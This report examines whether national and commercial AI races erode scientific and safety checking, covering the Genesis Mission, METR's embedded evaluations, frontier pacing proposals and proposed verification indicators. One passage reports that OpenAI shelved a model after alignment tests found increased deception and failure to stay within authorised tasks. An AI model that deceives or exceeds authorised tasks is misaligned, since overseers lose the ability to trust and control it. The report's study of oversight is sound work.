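The department demonstrated the platform on 22 July 2026, a month before its deadline, though FedScoop (2026) reported "several delays and false starts" beforehand. By October the department was funding 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). If all of them came from the March call, about 6 percent of the submissions succeeded. The list of challenges has grown from 26 to 33, and a new supercomputer, Lux, is running.

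Funding for the Genesis Mission is less certain. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to AI models. But both houses of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Senators have proposed up to about $468 million for Genesis work in three offices. Gil said the mission was "limited by funding".

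Critics find the goals hard to reconcile with cuts to federal science agencies, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). But Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). If the critics are right, the government is paying for more results while reducing the number of scientists who could check them, which would weaken checking even if nobody relaxed a rule.

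Progress so far has mostly been money, computers and new projects. The small teams were due to start in July, with their first reviews around the new year, so it is too early to say whether their results are reliable.

### China's plans

China's science ministry and natural science foundation began a joint programme on AI-driven research in March 2023. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, put science first among the six areas of its AI Plus plan, ahead of industry and consumer goods. The plan calls for AI models built for science, AI upgrades to laboratories and shared scientific datasets. Officials must also guard against opaque models and hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Both governments want faster discovery and shared data, but neither plan shows how much outsiders will be able to see in practice.

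On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering AI systems from development to use, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The announcement suggests that competition does not always lead governments to drop safety rules, but it is only a promise, and the agency that made it is also responsible for economic growth. The American Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest over nuclear tests. The standards concern the safety of AI systems, so they may do little to show whether a scientific claim made with AI is true.

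### Safety rules and urgency

The US Department of Energy argues that national urgency should change how it applies safety rules. Its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes the rules for high-hazard nuclear facilities as mostly well-intended but "no longer compatible with the urgency" of producing weapons. The department wants AI to read the safety requirements, run the analyses and write the documents, and it expects to halve the time spent on planning and paperwork. It also hopes that AI monitoring during production will greatly reduce the testing needed to approve materials for weapons.

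The department promises to maintain its safety standards, test the AI's work and keep experts in charge. Faster paperwork could even improve safety if engineers spent the time they saved thinking about hazards. But an all-clear from an AI is as hard to confirm for a nuclear facility as for a scientific paper. The reduction in physical testing is a bigger concern, since a simulation can only reveal the kinds of failure its designers know how to model. The Apollo 8 engineers found their fuel-line fault only by testing the line in a vacuum. These are still plans, though, and they don't show that any facility has become less safe.

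Trump has weakened two other checks more directly. On 20 January 2025 he revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Companies could still run the tests, but Biden's order no longer required them to share the results. Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which the Energy Department says the Genesis Mission builds on.

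The second check concerns nuclear power. On 23 May 2025, Trump signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which requires the regulator to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months. It also requires the regulator to reduce the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts separate from the regulator's staff, to the legal minimum. Trump's reasons included freeing the country from dependence on geopolitical rivals and supplying power for AI. Like Russia's registration of its Covid vaccine before the large trial, this is a documented case of a government weakening an independent safety check partly in the name of national competition.

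The nuclear order has other explanations. Companies had complained about slow licensing for decades, and Trump has cut regulation in many fields that have little to do with foreign rivals, so he might have signed a similar order even without such rivals. The order also applies to the safety of power station designs, not to scientific claims.

### Evidence that could help a rival

Competition among AI companies affects how much outsiders can see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. The public version leaves out most of the evidence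 METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

METR's access has varied over the year. Anthropic shared the full text of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed the redactions as well as the argument. In May, METR (2026) examined a different Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size, questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic used as part of its evidence. The report also relied heavily on evidence withheld from the public, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

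METR's staff can therefore check more than other outsiders. Readers of the November assessment know METR's conclusion but cannot test much of the reasoning, somewhat like readers of the Smyth Report in 1945. Some of the secrecy may be justified on safety grounds, because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model take more risks when they know a rival is close. But rivals can already learn from METR's published estimate that Anthropic is speeding up. The redacted evidence presumably contained more about how, and other experts would need those same details to check the estimate.

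Anthropic said it was worried about other developers in general. These may include Chinese companies, but they also include OpenAI, which is based in the same city. The redactions are therefore good evidence that commercial competition makes checking less open, but much weaker evidence that competition between countries does.

### A shelved model and evaluators inside the companies

Despite commercial competition, OpenAI shelved its flagship model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. The news came on 28 September. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited findings of more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

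OpenAI made this decision only weeks after the Navier–Stokes dispute, when its rivalry with Anthropic was intense. But the delay was short, because OpenAI released a later flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. OpenAI also ran the tests, set the standard and decided what to do. The decision shows that an internal check can work under competitive pressure, but not how often weaker results pass such a check.

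Both companies have since given outsiders more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the four organisations will publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

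Comparing METR to bank examiners is a little generous, because examiners have a legal right to be inside a bank, whereas METR works inside AI companies by agreement. An evaluator that expects to need access again next year may soften its criticism, though METR's blunt review in May suggests it has not. METR now works inside both companies and can compare them, which gives each company another reason to redact. If METR's methods have a blind spot, it could also miss the same problem in both.

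### How fast to go

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" AI systems that help build better AI. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, supported him.

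In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law requiring the leading AI developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period would give evaluators a fixed amount of time that a company could not shorten to beat a rival. If each generation of models takes six months to develop and a company could do nothing useful while it waited, a 90-day wait would stretch this to about nine months. In practice the company could keep working with its older models, so the delay would probably be smaller. But the wait would apply to every big advance, so the delays would add up, and a foreign rival without such a rule could gradually catch up. The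 argument about China is therefore stronger against repeated waits than against a single one.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Large companies can afford safety staff and lawyers more easily than small ones. But a waiting period for much stronger models would hold back whoever is in the lead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Lawmakers could address part of his objection by exempting smaller developers and letting someone other than the companies choose the evaluators.

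In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". His condition could allow quite strict checks if the American lead is large or if China adopts similar ones, but it could also rule out almost anything if officials always believe that China is about to overtake them. Kennedy's advisers could judge their rival's progress more easily, since they could see when a Soviet rocket had flown.

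On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain would pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. Both the United States and China belong to the G20, so an agreement there could meet Trump's condition. It would still need a way to confirm that each side was complying, which is the central problem in Katzke and Futerman's argument. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham also suggested agreeing international principles before passing a dedicated British law, so Britain may have neither if the talks drag on.

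### What national pressure explains

The strongest evidence that national pressure weakens checks comes from governments' decisions about their own rules. The reactor order changed how much time and outside expertise a safety review gets, and Trump's condition makes competition with China a limit on future guardrails. But his general dislike of regulation also explains part of these decisions. Researchers could separate the two motives by checking whether he cut safety reviews as sharply in industries where no foreign rival was close.

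The Genesis Mission's short deadlines and crowded competition for grants coincide with national pressure, but no one has yet identified weaker results caused by them. The department could have set the same deadlines just to satisfy an impatient president. The mission's main risk is that AI will produce results faster than scientists can check them, which could happen even without a foreign rival.

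National rivalry is also a reason to fund some checks. In the March call, the department asked for tools to detect tampering with scientific data or AI models, partly to protect American research from foreign adversaries. Attackers might tamper with either to make scientists reach false conclusions. Tools that find deliberately corrupted data could also help find accidental errors.

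## Indicators that checking is getting weaker

The Genesis Mission's annual reports might not show whether scientists are checking less, even over a decade. The ten indicators in the table, grouped by the four aspects of erosion, would help fill that gap. Three come from published research, and one is a ratio based on a request from AGMAI. This report proposes the other six, which nobody has tested.

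| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Baseline | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amount** | | | | |
| Verification pressure | New claims × hours per check ÷ expert hours available | Submission counts, surveys of reviewers | 1, where a field just keeps up | You and colleagues |
| Accepted review invitations | Invitations accepted ÷ invitations sent | Journals' submission systems | 43% in 2018, 22% in 2024 | Achim |
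| Quality gap | Quality of uncontested projects − quality of contested ones | Protein Data Bank scores | 0.4 standard deviations | Hill and Stein |
| Waivers | Safety requirements waived ÷ requirements that applied | Laboratory and launch records | The programme's earlier projects | Proposed here |
| **Timing** | | | | |
| Days to first check | Date of first independent check − date of announcement | Repositories, preprint servers | 30 days for the Yang–Mills proof | Proposed here |
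| 90-day share | Results independently checked within 90 days ÷ results announced | Repositories, preprint servers | None yet | Proposed here |
| Safety review time | Days of review ÷ days usual for similar work | Regulators' files | 1 | Proposed here |
| **Independence** | | | | |
| Chosen checkers | Checkers picked by the claimant ÷ all checkers | Committee lists, published reports | 0 of 9 in the group that judged new elements | Proposed here |
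| **Openness** | | | | |
| Disclosure | Results released with prompts and a count of failures ÷ results released | Companies' repositories | None yet | AGMAI's request, as a ratio |
| Redaction | Words removed ÷ words in the full safety report | Evaluators who see both versions | None yet | Proposed here |

### How the indicators can mislead

Nobody records how many expert hours a field has available, so an analyst can make its verification pressure look lower by guessing high. The indicator also needs a warning line, because a field does not fail as soon as claims outnumber checks. A published formula by You and colleagues gives the number of papers reviewers must check to keep scores close to true worth. If reviewers check a share *q* of the papers and judge the rest by appearance, with errors that vary as much as true worth does, the correlation between score and worth is 1/√(2 − *q*).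 Keeping it at 0.9 takes a *q* of 0.77, which means a verification pressure of about 1.3. The published formula would allow a pressure of 1.9, so 1.3 is the safer warning line.

A fall in accepted review invitations can exaggerate the loss of reviewing, as it did between 2018 and 2024, when the number of reviews stayed about the same. Editors should therefore also publish the number of completed reviews per submission. The quality gap between contested and uncontested work can shrink because uncontested work gets worse. Measuring the gap also requires a field that scores every result, and few fields besides structural biology do.

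Waiver counts depend on people asking for permission. A count of written waivers would have missed the oral agreement to start the Apollo 1 test.

The number of days to the first check depends on the starting date. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that a new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The manuscripts came out 15 days later, on 6 October. Counting from 6 October would leave out the period when OpenAI had the publicity and outsiders had nothing to check. The number can also be negative, if outsiders check a result before it is announced. In May, according to noze, OpenAI sent a proof privately to outside mathematicians, who wrote a companion paper to it.

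The 90-day share gives minor and major results equal weight. Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that an unchecked result does little harm until somebody builds on it, so a better version would count only results that other work already uses. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports such a case from the October release, in which a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that two other papers used.

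A shorter safety review may just be more efficient, and a longer one may only mean that the regulator has a backlog. Counting how many checkers were chosen by the group whose work they check can also be unfair to those checkers. OpenAI approached the experts who organised the checks of its October physics result, and the committee still found the company's formal theorem too weak. But a low share of chosen checkers may only mean that one outsider glanced at the work.

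A company can look good on disclosure by publishing the prompts for only its tidiest results. With redactions, what is removed matters more than how many words are removed. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment took out most of the key evidence, even if they covered few pages. A company can also keep its redaction share at zero by leaving sensitive evidence out of the full report.

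### The October release in numbers

The 90-day share for the release of 6 October is not due until 4 January 2027. An early reading depends almost entirely on what counts as a check. On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. If a check requires that confirmation, the share for formally proved results was zero. If a Lean proof alone counts, the share was 300 of 719 manuscripts, or 42 percent, on Signal Desk's figures of 9 October. A day earlier, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 Lean proofs among 722 manuscripts, or 22 percent. OpenAI may have added proofs in between, or the two outlets may have counted differently.

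Outside researchers have since re-proved at least one result, a faster method for multiplying matrices, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). That is one group out of 372, or 0.3 percent. The true share is probably much higher, because specialists often check a result without telling anyone and no public tally exists.

To estimate verification pressure, take the 419 manuscripts without a formal proof and the earlier assumption of 200 hours for each. More than 600 mathematicians answered AGMAI's survey about how companies should release results. If 600 of them each gave ten hours a week to checking for 13 weeks, the calculation would be

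- hours needed: 419 × 200 = 83,800
- hours available: 600 × 10 × 13 = 78,000
- verification pressure: 83,800 ÷ 78,000 = 1.07

That is below the warning line of 1.3, but ten hours a week is a lot to ask of people who have their own research and teaching. At two hours a week they would supply 15,600 hours. The pressure would then be 5.4, and they could properly check only 19 percent of the manuscripts. The estimate also leaves out the statement checks that the other 300 manuscripts need. The number of claims could easily rise, because the computing for an average result costs very roughly $100 to $1,000, according to Leech and colleagues.

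OpenAI published its prompts for ten results, so the disclosure share is at most

10 ÷ 372 = 2.7 percent

In October OpenAI also summarised the model's reasoning for the same ten results. In August it had released a narration of the model's thinking for all ten results it announced, so the share with an account of the reasoning fell from 100 percent to 2.7 percent in about two months, although the number stayed at ten. Disclosure of failures improved over the same period. In August, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had paid to attempt without success. In October OpenAI gave the total attempted, about 4,000, which implies some 3,600 failures. Analysts should therefore report the disclosure of prompts and of failures separately as well as together, because a single score would hide this improvement.

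### Data that exist and data that nobody collects

Publishers already report how many submissions they receive, and some also report their numbers of articles and reviewers. These figures provide the count of new claims needed to calculate verification pressure, but not the hours reviewers spend. Journals could ask reviewers to state their hours when submitting a report.

Retraction databases are also useful, though mainly for dates. Retraction Watch maintains one that anyone can download from Crossref, a nonprofit that registers scholarly papers. Analysts can use it to work out how long bad papers stood before journals withdrew them. Company releases need a separate source, since OpenAI recorded its October withdrawals in a log on its own GitHub page.

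Replication projects measure reliability more directly, but they are slow. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and finished 50 experiments from 23 papers after about eight years. None of the original papers described its experiments fully enough to repeat them without more information. The project is therefore a good baseline for openness, but it took too long to serve as an early warning.

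Indices such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, collect much of what the companies disclose about safety. The disclosures are more useful here than the grades, because a grade can change when the expert panel or the scoring rules change.

Part of the record already exists for the mathematics release. *OpenAI Math Collection*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), sorts 103 of the 372 groups by subject and marks those with a Lean proof. It also quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Adding the date and author of each outside check would make the catalogue a source for two of the timing indicators.

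No public source shows when results across a whole field were first independently checked, who picked the checkers, how often managers waive safety rules, or how much of each safety report a company removes. For the reports it reads in full, METR could publish the share that was redacted without revealing any of the evidence. AGMAI has asked companies to use repositories that give each paper a permanent identifier and record every later change, which would provide reliable dates. Research groups could supply more data by keeping the map of claims that Celik and Al-Hashimi propose, which records when somebody checked each claim and who was responsible.

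### Four past cases

Soyuz 1 is the clearest warning. Soviet managers waived their most important requirement in 1967 when they put a crew aboard without first completing a successful automated flight. They had also relaxed it for the 1965 spacewalk, so the waiver was part of a pattern. The indicator would not have identified the parachute problem, which nobody suspected, but it would have given a reason to wait. Only insiders could have calculated it, because Soviet officials hid most of their failures.

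The indicators would have missed the problems with Hwang Woo-suk's cloning papers. About 700 days passed between his first announcement in February 2004 and the university panel's findings on it in January 2006. The indicator for days to first check would have looked bad throughout, but almost as bad for an honest paper in the same field, since few laboratories had the human eggs to repeat the work, so editors would probably have ignored it. A more useful sign was that the team had supplied the DNA results itself, which none of the ten indicators captures well. The share of chosen checkers comes closest if the analyst counts the people who produced the test data as checkers.

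For cold fusion, different indicators point to different conclusions about whether checking was weak. Pons and Fleischmann released so few details that an indicator of experimental openness would have raised an alarm. But hundreds of groups that the two chemists had not chosen tried the experiment, and physicists had identified serious errors by early May, about 40 days after the announcement. The openness indicator would have correctly flagged a poor announcement, but it would have been a bad predictor of whether outsiders would catch the mistake.

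The indicators would have raised a false alarm about the FDA's handling of Covid vaccines in 2020, even though the safety check was adequate. The agency accepted two months of safety data instead of the six it wants for a full licence, which cut the safety review time to a third of its usual value, but two months was long enough to catch most harmful reactions. The waiver indicator would have missed the FDA's worse decision, to authorise blood plasma six weeks earlier, because the agency waived no fixed requirement.

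Analysts could avoid some false alarms by requiring an indicator to stay worse for two years, since erosion means a lasting decline in checking. That would remove the alarms for the vaccine and cold fusion, while Soyuz 1 would still qualify because of the 1965 flight. But two years is too long to wait if the next project could kill someone, so analysts should look into a waiver of a major safety rule immediately.

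The test is also too easy, because anyone who chooses indicators after reading about a disaster can make them fit it. A fair test would set the formulas and warning thresholds now and apply them to races whose outcome nobody yet knows.

### Separating a race from a general trend

An indicator that gets worse after a government launches a programme may have been getting worse anyway. At the ecology and evolution journals that Achim cites, the share of review invitations that led to a completed review fell by about 1.6 percentage points a year between 2003 and 2015, although there was no national race in ecology. Researchers who studied a field in such a race for three years could find a drop of almost 5 points and wrongly blame the race.

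The remedy is to subtract the change in similar fields outside the programme:

race effect = (raced after − raced before) − (unraced after − unraced before)

If the share of completed reviews fell by 8 percentage points in fields on the Genesis Mission's list in the three years after November 2025, and by 5 points in comparable fields not on it, the estimated effect of the programme would be a fall of 3 points. Franzoni and colleagues used much the same method when they compared countries before and after they began to reward publication.

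The method assumes that the two groups of fields would have changed alike without the programme. This is doubtful for the Genesis Mission, because officials presumably chose fields where AI looked promising, and the number of papers there would have grown faster anyway. Researchers can test the assumption by comparing the two groups over several years before the programme began. They can also match fields by how quickly scientists adopted AI, using the word-frequency method of Kusumegi and colleagues.

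The growth of the Genesis list from 26 challenges to 33 allows a further comparison. The seven later challenges can be compared with the original 26 up to the date they joined, and they probably resemble the original 26 more closely than fields that officials never chose do. But seven is a small number, and scientists who expected their field to join may have started hurrying early.

Another useful comparison would be between scientists in the same field in different countries. If American protein scientists began cutting corners and those in countries without a programme did not, neither the subject nor the technology could easily explain the difference. But scientists in different countries submit to the same journals and rely on the same reviewers. A large increase in American papers would slow down checking for everyone, so the comparison would understate the programme's harm.

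For each field, researchers should record races between companies separately from races between countries. OpenAI and Anthropic were racing in mathematics in 2026 with no visible pressure from a government. If mathematics were classed as a raced field only because a national programme also covered it, the damage done by the companies would be attributed to the government. Researchers should also look for fields where a government is pushing hard and no company is, since these would give the best evidence about national pressure.

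Programmes may also improve checking. The Genesis call of March 2026 paid for tools that validate results, so the estimated effect could be positive. Researchers can still reconstruct some pre-programme figures from journals' submission systems. Data on waivers and the choice of checkers will be much harder to recover, because nobody was tracking them.

### Gaming, and why more errors can be good news

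People change their behaviour when others judge them by a number. A company could raise its 90-day share by formalising its easiest results first or padding a release with trivial ones. It could improve its days to first check by asking a friendly professor for a quick opinion before the announcement. An agency could reduce its waivers to zero by abolishing the waived rule.

A random sample is harder to manipulate, because the company could prepare for it only by improving all its results. After a release, someone outside the company would choose results at random and pay independent experts to check them thoroughly. If 60 manuscripts drawn from the 419 without formal proofs all turned out to be sound, readers could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 5 percent of the 419 were faulty. At 200 hours each, checking the 60 would take 12,000 hours, a seventh of the time needed to check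 all 419.

Counts of detected errors are the easiest measure to misread, because the number found depends on how hard people look:

errors found = errors present × share that checkers catch

The number of errors found can rise even as research improves. If a field has 10 errors and its checkers catch 20 percent, they find 2. If the next year it has 8 errors but better checkers catch half, they find 4. Likewise, the papers classifying the finite simple groups did not get worse when Axiom Math found 96 errors in them. A government that punished laboratories for rising error counts would give them a reason to stop looking for errors.

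When a field reports more errors, the time it took to find them helps explain the increase. If the field is finding errors sooner, its checking has probably improved, but if the errors are years old, the checks at the time were probably too weak. OpenAI withdrew its three faulty manuscripts within a day, *The Lancet* took 13 days to retract the Surgisphere study, and Hwang's first paper was retracted after nearly two years.

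Two teams can also estimate how many errors remain by checking the same papers separately. Suppose one team finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The first team caught 6 of the second team's 10, or 60 percent. If it catches errors at that rate generally, there are about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 in all. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 remain. The method fails if both teams use AI models that miss the same errors. If the teams had 9 errors in common, the estimate would be about 13, the number they had found, and the papers would appear to have no errors left.
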